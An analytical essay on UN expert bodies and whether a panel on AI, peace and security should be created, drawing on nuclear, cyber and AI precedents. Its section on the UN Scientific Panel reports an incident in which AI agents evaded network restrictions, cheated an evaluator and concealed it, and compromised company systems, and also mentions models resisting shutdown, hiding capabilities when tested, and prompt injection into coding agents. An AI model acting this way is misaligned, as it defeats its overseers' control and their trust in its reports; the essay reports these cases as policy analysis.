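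The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine still have not, according to ETV Bharat's *UN Spotlights Nuclear Weapon States' Refusal To Ratify Test Ban Treaty* (2026). The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network operates anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. So the experts gave governments a reliable way to check a ban, but this was not enough to bring the ban into force.

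AI researchers could copy the exercises by having American and Chinese institutes run the same test on the same openly available model, compare their results, and find out the reasons for any differences. Such practice seems necessary because the models that Jensen and colleagues tested were so inconsistent. Governments should know whether two laboratories can get the same measurement before they let an agreement depend on it.

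### The cyber groups

The UN's groups of governmental experts on cyber security had a more political job. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to form each group, and he chose the states, which always included the five permanent members of the Security Council. Each state sent an expert, usually a diplomat or official. The experts met in private for a few weeks spread over a year or more, and published a report only if everyone agreed.

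The first group, in 2004 and 2005, could not agree on a report, but later ones did better:

- In 2013, 15 experts agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace.
- In 2015, 20 experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, one of which says that a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure.
- In 2017, 25 experts failed to agree on a report.

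American and Chinese experts took part in all three. The 2017 group failed because its members disagreed over how to apply the law that earlier groups had recognised. Western members wanted the report to address self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace, and Russia and China reportedly opposed parts of the text too. The rules required consensus, so the group ended two years of meetings without a report.

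The successes carried weight because the experts spoke for their governments. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping welcomed that year's report as part of their own agreement on cyber theft. But the report's norms were voluntary and did not stop attacks. In December 2015, five months after a group that included a Russian expert issued the report, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out.

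The year after the 2017 failure, the General Assembly started two rival processes. The United States favoured one, and Russia favoured the other, which was open to all states. Both reached consensus in 2021, and in July 2025 states agreed on a permanent forum.

These groups are a poor model for scientific assessment because they negotiated rules and examined little evidence. They do show the danger of having one group both assess evidence and negotiate rules. If the proposed body had to agree on what happened in a cyberattack and also on whether the victim could lawfully strike back, a disagreement about the law could block its factual findings.

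### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

The last big UN study of nuclear war's effects dates from the late 1980s. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new panel to update it. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. The full Assembly approved it on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the voting record for *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (UN General Assembly, 2024).

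China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. France, Russia and Britain voted against, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea abstained. The United States abstained in the committee and did not vote in December. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, France and Britain reportedly tried and failed to persuade other NATO members to vote no. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024), the physicist Laura Grego said there was "no good rationale" for rejecting an independent scientific study.

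Three permanent members of the Security Council voted against the panel but could not stop it. The General Assembly's disarmament committee decides by majority, unlike other multilateral disarmament meetings, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*. No country has a veto in the full Assembly either. Supporters of a body on AI and peace could also seek approval through the committee and the Assembly.

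Under the resolution, the Secretary-General appoints 21 scientists, who serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. Anyone qualified could apply, and governments and scientific institutions could nominate people. Guterres announced the members on 17 July 2025, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs notice *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*. They include a scientist from Los Alamos, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, and another from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's. The vice-chair, Andrew Haines, is a professor in London, although Britain voted against the panel. None of the 21 has a Russian affiliation on the UN's list.

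The panel first met on 4 and 5 September 2025 and split into three working groups, according to its chair's progress report, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (Cetto, 2025). One group studies the physical effects of nuclear explosions, another the direct harm to people, farming and ecosystems, and the third how damage would spread through economies and infrastructure. The panel can commission studies as well as review existing ones, and it must consult other scientists and affected communities.

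The UN's scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war was still at work in 2026. In April, the UN's disarmament chief described its progress in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (Nakamitsu, 2026). She counted 20 members, one fewer than the Secretary-General had appointed. UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) lists a meeting in Geneva in the week of 14 September. The General Assembly will consider the final report in 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the nuclear powers will take it seriously.

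The panel has little funding. The resolution calls for voluntary contributions from states and provides UN meeting facilities for up to ten days of consultations a year in 2025 and 2026. Nakamitsu thanked Ireland and New Zealand for their financial support. A similar panel on AI would be cheap to create, but it could not pay for much testing without help from rich countries or foundations.

### Rigour against legitimacy

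Two groups of researchers have tried to work out which of these arrangements would suit AI. Both start from the tension between rigor and legitimacy. A rigorous report follows the evidence even when governments dislike the result, while a legitimate report is one that governments accept as a basis for their decisions, usually because they had some part in it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* calls this tension the central dilemma for such panels.

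Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could satisfy both demands, and recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years on AI's benefits and risks, and governments would help write it, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrower report every year on the risks of the most advanced systems. It would have a different host, such as the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes. If only one process were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable.

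The paper draws on a workshop of experts in July 2024 and a comparison of existing panels. It does not measure how much each panel influenced governments, and not every author agrees with every point. Its one good example of a fast and independent report is the international report on AI safety that the British government commissioned in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was its chair and had full control of the text. An interim version was ready by May 2024. Experts from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN could comment and record dissent, and Ireland's representative recorded a complaint that the tone was too negative.

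IPBES, the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, is more flexible than the IPCC. It forms working groups as it needs them and accepts government reports and local knowledge as well as academic papers. But a 2019 review suggested that it should do more to feed its work into policy, so more flexible rules do not automatically make a panel more useful.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to get rigour and legitimacy from one body. They wrote while governments were negotiating the Scientific Panel, and they proposed three layers:

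1. Working groups of 15 to 20 specialists would each report twice a year, and would issue extra reports when something urgent came up.
2. A committee of 15 to 20 scientists without current ties to governments or companies would combine those findings into an annual report.
3. A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, would approve the scientists' appointments and the annual report.

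The scientists' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. With 40 members, that would take 27 votes, so neither the US nor China could rewrite a finding alone. But 14 states together could block approval of a report. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote.

Morse and colleagues argue that governments pay more attention to a report they have approved. In support, they cite the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IAEA, where councils of states oversee technical work. These examples are only partly convincing, because the two councils mainly deal with standards, budgets and appointments, and voting on a safety standard is different from voting on whether a finding is true. Airlines and nuclear operators also have practical reasons to cooperate with these agencies, which AI companies lack.

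Robert Trager of Oxford worked on both papers, so they differ on how to divide the work rather than on what makes a good report. In the end, governments rejected a council of states and gave the Scientific Panel 40 individual members.

The case for two reports is stronger when one of them concerns peace. Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN report to be broad because many countries care more about benefiting from AI than about its dangers. The Scientific Panel now covers that broad subject, so a separate body on AI and peace would not need to cover development to win every government's support. It could work more like UNSCEAR, with a small membership, a narrow subject and no requirement that governments approve its text.

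The UN body's members could be independent scientists, government nominees or a mixture. Government nominees know what their governments will accept and may be able to get information from them. The seismologists worked well as government nominees, but their task was technical and anyone could check their answers. A nominee asked whether an army's software caused an attack may have instructions to deny it. For the nuclear war panel, governments can nominate people, but the Secretary-General chooses the members, who serve in a personal capacity. This is a reasonable compromise. It gives members formal protection, though it will not protect a Chinese or American weapons scientist whose employer dislikes the report.

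### Consensus or majority

A majority vote was enough to create the nuclear war panel and would be enough to create the proposed body, but deciding the body's findings by majority vote is harder to defend. If its American and Chinese scientists agreed that a rogue AI agent had caused an attack, both governments would have a reason to believe them, but Beijing would probably ignore the same finding if the Chinese members had been outvoted.

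Full consensus has the opposite weakness, because a single member can hold up everything. The experts could publish their findings with any dissent attached, and name the evidence they disagree about. Morse and colleagues recommend that reports include every credible position, partly because this shows readers how uncertain the subject is. Participants at a February 2024 workshop, summarised in the Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance*, similarly wanted a forum for diverse views as well as a search for agreement.

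A government could also use dissent dishonestly, by getting its expert to object to every inconvenient finding and then claiming that the science was unsettled. Asking dissenters to give reasons and evidence would make this more awkward but would not prevent it.

### Full assessments or short warnings

The IPCC can spend years on a report because most of its evidence will still be valid when the report comes out. Evidence about AI goes out of date much faster, as AISI's cyber estimates did. If an AI panel took as long as the nuclear war panel, with almost three years between the vote and the report, it would describe systems that companies had already replaced.

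Academic publishing is too slow as well. Pouget and colleagues note that important AI research often appears without peer review, and the British-led report had to use some of it. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* argues that AI needs faster reporting and a wider mix of expertise than traditional panels have.

Short reports could help a panel publish findings sooner. Morse and colleagues suggest that working groups publish urgent findings as preliminary drafts as soon as they approve them, and that the main committee finalise the drafts later. The Scientific Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach shows that a UN group can respond to a single event.

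There is time to correct a mistake in a climate report, but experts who hastily blamed the wrong country for a cyberattack could help start the conflict their brief was meant to prevent. A rapid brief should therefore include only what the experts have established, such as which software did the damage, and leave out who gave the order until they have better evidence. The experts would also need to publish any correction as prominently as the original brief.

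How officers under pressure respond to a computer's advice will change less from year to year than the newest model's ability to break into a network. The body could cover slow-changing subjects like the first in a full assessment every two or three years, and fast-changing ones like the second in short updates.

### Who holds the evidence

UNSCEAR and the seismologists could detect the effects of nuclear tests from abroad, an advantage that nobody studying AI has. Fallout drifted across borders, so scientists could measure it in milk and soil anywhere in the world, and seismic waves from underground explosions reached foreign stations. This evidence was available even though Moscow and Washington kept their bomb designs secret.

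AI systems produce no such signal. Test results, records of what an agent did and data on how people use a model usually belong to the company that runs the system. Participants at the Royal Society workshop noted that a company can sell AI without sharing any of this information, whereas sharing information is a condition of taking part in international aviation. They also found it unclear what counts as an AI incident, since AI often worsens a familiar problem such as a cyberattack. If a UN panel asked companies to report "AI incidents" without defining the term, it would get very inconsistent answers.

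Pouget and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary, either a national safety institute or a non-profit, could collect data from companies, remove commercial secrets and anything that identifies a customer, and pass on the rest. Governments could require companies to report, or give legal protection to those that report honestly. One participant in the workshop behind the paper said companies were meaningfully interested in such arrangements.

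Another reply is to let a few experts see confidential records under an agreement that allows them to publish only their conclusions. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows that outside researchers can examine what a company's agents did. But readers must trust experts whose evidence they cannot check, and a company that grants access voluntarily can choose whom it lets in and what they see.

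Nationality makes this harder. An American company is unlikely to let a Chinese scientist read its security records, and a Chinese company would be just as cautious with an American. The seismologists' solution may be easier to copy than a shared inspection team. Each country operated its own stations and sent readings in an agreed format to common data centres. National AI institutes could likewise test their own companies' models with an agreed method and send the results to the UN. A country could still cheat by leaving out a bad result. Neighbouring countries' stations would reveal missing seismic data, but other countries could check AI results only for models they can also download or use.

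Military secrecy is the largest obstacle, since states will not give any UN panel access to their targeting software or early-warning systems. The nuclear war panel avoids a similar problem by studying the effects of nuclear weapons, which it can work out from open physics without seeing anyone's war plans. A panel on AI could run simulated crises with commercial models and volunteer officers to study how people react to a false warning. It could then tell every nuclear-armed state which designs are dangerous, but it could not find out whether any of them had built one.

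## The UN's Scientific Panel on AI as a working example

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of scientists who assess AI for the UN, first met in March 2026. It published a preliminary report on 1 July and a shorter brief on AI agents in September. Both deal only with civilian AI, but they are the best evidence of how fast UN experts on AI can work, what information they can get, and how close they can come to questions of war and peace.

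### Rules and members

Under resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints for three years. The Assembly told him to look for expertise in AI and related fields, to balance regions and genders, and to give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

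There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them. The General Assembly appointed the 40 people he proposed over American opposition, for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The American diplomat quoted by Inquirer Plus also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them. The open call had published criteria, but with about 65 candidates for each place, the reviewers and Guterres had a lot of discretion.

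Members serve in a personal capacity. They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests before appointment and keep the disclosure up to date. They have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", so each has promised not to take instructions from any government.

One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The United States and China each have the maximum of two members:

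| Member | Country | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Vipin Kumar | United States | Professor of computer science, University of Minnesota |
| Martha Palmer | United States | Retired professor of linguistics, University of Colorado |
| Haitao Song | China | Dean of the AI research institute, Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| Jian Wang | China | Cloud-computing specialist, Chinese Academy of Engineering; founder of Alibaba Cloud |

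Britain, France and Russia have one member each, so all five permanent members of the Security Council have a national on the Scientific Panel.

The Scientific Panel reviews existing research and does none of its own. It presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue and can issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are needed. The co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

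The resolution asked the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and invited donors to help with the rest. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the preliminary report, and nine rapporteurs came from other UN agencies and departments, including one from the department that runs peacekeeping. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, and did not include the US or Chinese government.

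### The preliminary report

The members wrote the report in about three months. They met in person once, for three days in Madrid, and held more than 60 meetings online. They divided the subject into seven domains:

1. AI science, advances and trajectories;
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
3. economic implications;
4. security, systems and the environment;
5. human rights, information and democracy;
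6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
7. management, governance and reliability.

According to The National, Ressa summed up the findings at the launch: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed."

According to measurements the Scientific Panel cited, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Tests are also becoming less reliable, because models may have memorised the answers, and some can tell when researchers are testing them and might hide what they can do. Governments may therefore get clear evidence of a danger only when it is too late to act on it, a problem the report calls an "evidence dilemma".

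Power is concentrating because a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, develop the leading models. The report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Even most rich countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

The panel's members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

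The report also discusses AI's benefits at length. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening worked because a network of clinics already existed to treat the patients it identified, and the members draw the same lesson for schools and farms.

The Scientific Panel required "broad consensus" for its findings, and no member had to endorse every point. That is a sensible way to get 40 people from 37 countries to finish a report in three months, but readers cannot tell whether the American and Chinese members agreed on any given sentence. This matters little for a finding about eye clinics, but it would be the first thing both governments wanted to know about a finding on who caused a cyberattack.

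The text also shows signs of haste. The executive summary says automated laboratories have made materials discovery ten times faster, but the body of the report claims only a tenfold increase in data throughput. The summary also says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country, while the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60 per cent, compares 2018 with 1940, and limits the claim to the United States. Neither error changes a main conclusion. But wide consultation with outside experts was due only after publication, and a hostile government could exploit errors like these in a report about a military incident.

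### Security and the military limit

Security shares a three-page chapter with the environment. Most of the security material is about hacking, including a case study of how the same model can help both attackers and defenders. After Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began using advanced models to look for security bugs, it fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An attacker with such a model could find the same bugs first. AI systems can also be attacked. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in material that coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

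The members argue that shared international standards could stop companies and countries from cutting corners on safety to get ahead of their rivals. They do not examine how an attack on a power grid, for example, could turn two governments against each other, although the mandate does not prevent them from studying this when the attacker is a criminal or a stray AI agent.

Under the heading "Scope of mandate", the report quotes the non-military limit and states that it does not address military applications or lethal autonomous weapons. It adds that the malicious use of chemical and biological technology also falls outside the mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain. The Scientific Panel can therefore assess whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it would help a military laboratory make the same one.

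Bengio and Ressa have so far applied the limit strictly. Their list of possible future briefs includes the environment, child safety, space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets, but not peace and security. The members left the list open.

### The brief on AI agents

The Scientific Panel's first thematic brief covered yet another subject, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The panel published its assessment of the attack on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended and less than four weeks after the detailed accounts of it came out. No other panel in the previous section's comparison has a record of working that fast.

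To save time, the members released an "advance unedited version", which they wanted ready for the leaders then gathering in New York, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). According to the UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN will post updated versions and keep the earlier ones listed, so readers can see what has changed.

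According to the brief, between May and July the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps.

The members' central idea is misalignment, in which a capable system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users intended. They distinguish it from errors made out of ignorance, which usually decrease as a system becomes more capable. Greater capability can make misalignment worse, because better planning makes a system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. In this case the wrong goal was "cheating" on an evaluation, according to the passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. In METR's slightly narrower account, the agents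 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. The two accounts are compatible if learning about the scoring was a step towards cheating.

According to Bengio, people can lose control of an AI system when three conditions coincide: the system has a goal that its makers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. He said all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory" in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. They made no recommendations, but they described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity use incident reports and independent scrutiny.

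The press release makes a much bolder claim, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident is weak evidence for this, particularly since the Scientific Panel also concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. If OpenAI left out ordinary precautions, its agents' escape does not prove that those precautions no longer work. The panel's members reply that training can produce agents that knowingly break safety rules and conceal it, so more capable agents might plan ways around even good safeguards. This fear is reasonable, and other research on misaligned agents supports it, but it is a forecast about future systems.

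The members' most important remark for the proposed body is that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security" as well as of corporate governance. Collective security, the principle behind the UN Charter's system for keeping the peace, means that states treat a threat to one of them as a concern for all. The members gave two reasons: an AI failure in one company can spread across national borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

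The first reason is still mostly hypothetical, because this breach caused no dispute between governments. The second is stronger, because a government that has only its own companies' incident reports will miss warnings that others have already had. Airline regulators, by comparison, learn from crashes in other countries. A scientific panel could help governments pool their reports, and the argument for doing so does not depend on any forecast of how dangerous AI will become.

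### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, alongside the ITU's annual AI summit. The resolution gives it no power to make decisions. It consists of a session for senior government representatives, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's report and thematic discussions. Its formal product is a summary by the two co-chairs, whom the president of the General Assembly appoints.

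The UN sent the report to all 193 member states, but it came out only five days before the meeting opened, so governments had little time to use it there. A foreign ministry without AI specialists would have struggled to turn some 40 dense pages into a national position by then. Five days is enough for a report to give delegates the common scientific starting point the UN wanted, but hardly enough for it to become the basis of an agreement.

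In September, some governments asked for more than discussion. On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. Guterres welcomed it and noted its call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief cannot have prompted the declaration, which diplomats must have drafted earlier, but the two documents broadly agree and Guterres endorsed both.

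The second Global Dialogue should be a better test. It will meet in New York in May 2027, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due, according to the UN's page on the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The meeting's co-chairs must also consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. So for the first time, diplomats will negotiate a text with the panel's findings in front of them. But the Dialogue, like the panel, is limited to non-military matters, so it would be the wrong place to take a finding about AI and war if the panel ever produced one.

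### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned in November 2023. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Britain's AISI provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union, the OECD and the UN, nominated advisers who could comment on drafts.

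China backed the 2026 edition. The United States had backed the previous edition, but TIME magazine reported that it declined to back this one. American researchers still contributed to it.

| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | General Assembly | British government |
| Who leads it | Bengio and Ressa | Bengio |
| Who writes it | 40 members | More than 100 experts |
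| Subject | Civilian AI of all kinds, including its benefits | General-purpose AI and its risks |
| Governments' role | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| United States in 2026 | Opposed the appointments; two American members | Did not back it; American researchers took part |
| China in 2026 | Two Chinese members | Backed it |

The two efforts overlap considerably. The Scientific Panel's preliminary report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, including for the "evidence dilemma". A critic could fairly ask why the UN needed 40 more experts to repeat a point Bengio's other team had already made.

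One answer is that the two reports have different readers. A government that had no part in the British-led report may trust one from a body that the General Assembly created without a vote. The arrangement also resembles the pair of reports that Pouget and colleagues recommended, except that the UN one appears every year and governments stay out of the drafting. The overlap will do little harm if the Scientific Panel relies on the other report for technical risks and spends its own time on what those risks mean for poorer countries. But if both teams keep surveying the same research on frontier AI, they will waste time that neither can spare, including Bengio's.

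The United States withheld its support from the International AI Safety Report, even though the report has no UN secretariat, no General Assembly vote and no power over anyone. This makes it harder to argue that a better design would bring Washington in.

### Criticisms and the record so far

Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, criticized the founding resolution for not specifying how the Scientific Panel should set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, member governments decide how to handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and approve reports. The Scientific Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write the rules themselves and then apply them to their colleagues.

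He also objected that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The resolution requires them to disclose this but does not say when an interest should exclude someone from working on a finding. An employee of a rival company, for example, would have an obvious interest in the result of a brief about OpenAI and Hugging Face. The simplest remedy would be to publish which members worked on each brief and which stood aside.

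*Dependence on UN staff.* According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, and did not want its digital office to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, and UN staff helped with drafting. As safeguards, the drafters answered to the Scientific Panel on content, and the panel's findings do not need UN approval.

Nothing published so far suggests that officials softened a finding, but a few passages in the report suit the UN, which hosts the panel. The report calls the UN the "foremost global forum" on risks of this scale, describes a UN-based platform for talks with AI companies as a "promising option", and suggests that Guterres's proposed fund for AI "may help" poorer countries. The members may well believe all this, but an American critic will notice it in a report that is supposed to be non-prescriptive.

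The Scientific Panel has produced more than its small budget would suggest, but this took more than four online meetings a week for three months. Its members have other jobs and are unlikely to be able to keep up that pace until 2029 while also responding to incidents. Oweke also noted that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. A body that assessed threats to peace would need staff who could start work on the day of an attack.

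*Broad scope.* The same 40 people must cover crop forecasts, chatbots that encourage suicidal users, the labour market and attacks on power grids. This breadth probably helped win governments' support, but it leaves little room for depth, as the three pages on security and the environment show. The September brief covered a single subject and, largely for that reason, was far more useful on it than the July report.

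The most serious weakness is that the Scientific Panel's members have no right to test a company's models or see its records. They complain in the preliminary report that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. For the brief, they relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own disclosures, METR's investigation and other research. The brief therefore helped readers interpret the breach, but METR had established what happened, with OpenAI's cooperation. If OpenAI had refused, the Panel would have had little more than the two companies' versions of events and no power to demand anything else.

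A new UN body would also lack access unless states or companies agreed to grant it. The lack of access is therefore a reason not to create another panel, though critics cite it as a reason to create one.

### Would a wider mandate be enough?

The Scientific Panel can already do part of what supporters want from the proposed body. It has assessed a runaway system within ten weeks. It could do the same for a forged message that criminals spread during a crisis, or for an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network. These are among the cases where shared facts would help most, and the panel could assess them without a change to its mandate as long as no armed force is involved.

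Investigators often don't know at the start whether an incident is military. Suppose that an AI agent shuts down a port, and the government suspects a rival's army. The Scientific Panel may study the incident if a company's agent escaped during a test, but not if a military cyber unit sent it. The Panel would therefore need to know where the agent came from before it could tell whether it was allowed to investigate. Its members have applied the limit strictly so far, so they would probably stay away, and the two governments would have to do without the Panel's help when an independent account was most valuable.

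The General Assembly could fix this with a few words, for instance by allowing the Scientific Panel to assess any incident that involves a general-purpose AI system until there is good evidence that an armed force was responsible. The Panel's members have said they are ready to take on new tasks from member states. Using the Panel instead of creating a new body would save the cost of another selection process and secretariat, and it would keep American, Chinese and Russian experts in a group where they already work together.

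Reopening the resolution has risks, though. Governments may also use the coming review of the Compact to decide whether the Scientific Panel continues. If supporters ask for a military mandate then, they would give its opponents something to bargain with. The United States and Russia voted against even informal exchanges on military AI, and some developing countries might prefer to protect the work on health, languages and jobs. A separate resolution before the review would be safer, but opponents could still raise the Scientific Panel's future in those negotiations.

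Supporters could try to turn one American argument to their advantage. When the United States opposed the Scientific Panel as an overreach, its representative asked the UN to concentrate on "core missions" such as international peace and security, according to Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. Advice on how AI could start a war would seem to fit that description. But she also said that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate, so the argument is more likely to embarrass Washington than to persuade it.

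Even with a broader mandate, the current members would not be the right people for every question. The UN chose them for their knowledge of AI and its effects on society, but assessing how a targeting system changes an officer's judgement, or what an early-warning centre does with a doubtful signal, requires people who have worked in those settings. The Scientific Panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, and UNIDIR could supply some of those experts. However, an academic in Shanghai or Minnesota who joined to study civilian AI may not want to endorse a finding about their own country's armed forces, and their government may prevent them from doing so.

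A modest extension to cover incidents of unknown origin would therefore remove much of the case for a separate body on cyberattacks and runaway agents. It would weaken the case much less for nuclear warning, targeting and military decision-making, because those subjects need different experts and most of the evidence on them is secret. A separate body could reasonably take them on, but it would be smaller and more specialised than the one Guterres called for in 2023.

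## How expert advice could reach the Security Council

A specialised group on AI and war could do careful work for years without changing what any government does. It would have most influence if its findings reached the Security Council, the only UN organ that can order states to act. But the Council has no duty to consult scientists, and on AI it has mostly heard from speakers that month's president invited.

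### The Council's record on AI

Britain called the Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yi Zeng, who later joined the Advisory Body, briefed the members. The Council adopted no text, so the main result was Guterres's promise to convene experts.

In October 2024 four experts briefed the Council on quantum technology, brain implants and artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people), among other subjects. All 15 members then agreed on a presidential statement, according to the United Nations' *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024). In it, the Council acknowledged that science can help it keep the peace. Presidential statements need every member's consent but do not require states to do anything.

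The United States, under President Joe Biden, called the next meeting on AI, held on 19 December 2024. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) summarises the positions. The United States favoured global consensus and promoted a network of national AI safety institutes. China opposed rules written by a small number of countries, and Russia opposed the Council discussing AI as a separate subject at all. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the members that there was no evidence of an existential risk from current AI. The Council again adopted nothing.

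In April 2025 Council members held an "Arria formula" meeting, an informal discussion that any member can host without the Council's agreement and that has no formal outcome. Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* gives the theme as "safe, inclusive, trustworthy AI".

South Korea held the Council's presidency in September 2025 and invited Bengio to brief an open debate, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bengio takes the risk of catastrophe far more seriously than LeCun does. Both have won the Turing Award, so a diplomat without technical staff could not easily have judged between them. A standing group could at least have told the Council where researchers disagree and what evidence each side has.

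The debate took place on 24 September and produced no agreed text. The United States, by then under President Trump, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Russia argued that the Council would duplicate work elsewhere. Slovenia suggested that the Council receive regular briefings on how AI affects peace and the conflicts on its agenda.

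On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term on the Council, Slovenia issued a statement with France, Denmark and Greece. The four undertook to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's mandate, which is UN language for keeping a subject under review. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center thought the vague wording was useful because it let interested members monitor AI's effects on security without reopening the argument over who should govern the technology. That seems generous, since the other eleven members, including four of the five permanent ones, did not join the statement, and four members cannot commit the whole Council to monitoring AI.

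The Council discussed AI several times in September 2026. On 2 September it held an informal interactive dialogue, a type of closed meeting, about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. On 11 September it discussed terrorists' use of AI and drones, and members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years after tense talks over its wording on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council and pressed for global safety rules, but no Council decision is known to have followed.

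The most concrete step was the creation of an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security, which Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) had recommended. Latvia and Greece took the initiative to set it up on 23 October, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Русия среща нов противник начело на Съвета за сигурност*. The group first met on 18 November, Global Issues reported.

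On the Council, the "experts" in such a group are normally the diplomats who follow a subject for each country's mission. They need scientific advice themselves, so the new group would be a natural audience for the proposed body and does not replace that body.

### What Guterres asked for in November 2026

Latvia also held an open debate on 24 November about resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change. Its ambassador had said beforehand that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI, which she saw as a job for the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. The planned speakers included the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross and a Microsoft executive, according to WAM's *مجلس الأمن يناقش دور التكنولوجيا في تسوية النزاعات وتعزيز الأمن الدولي*.

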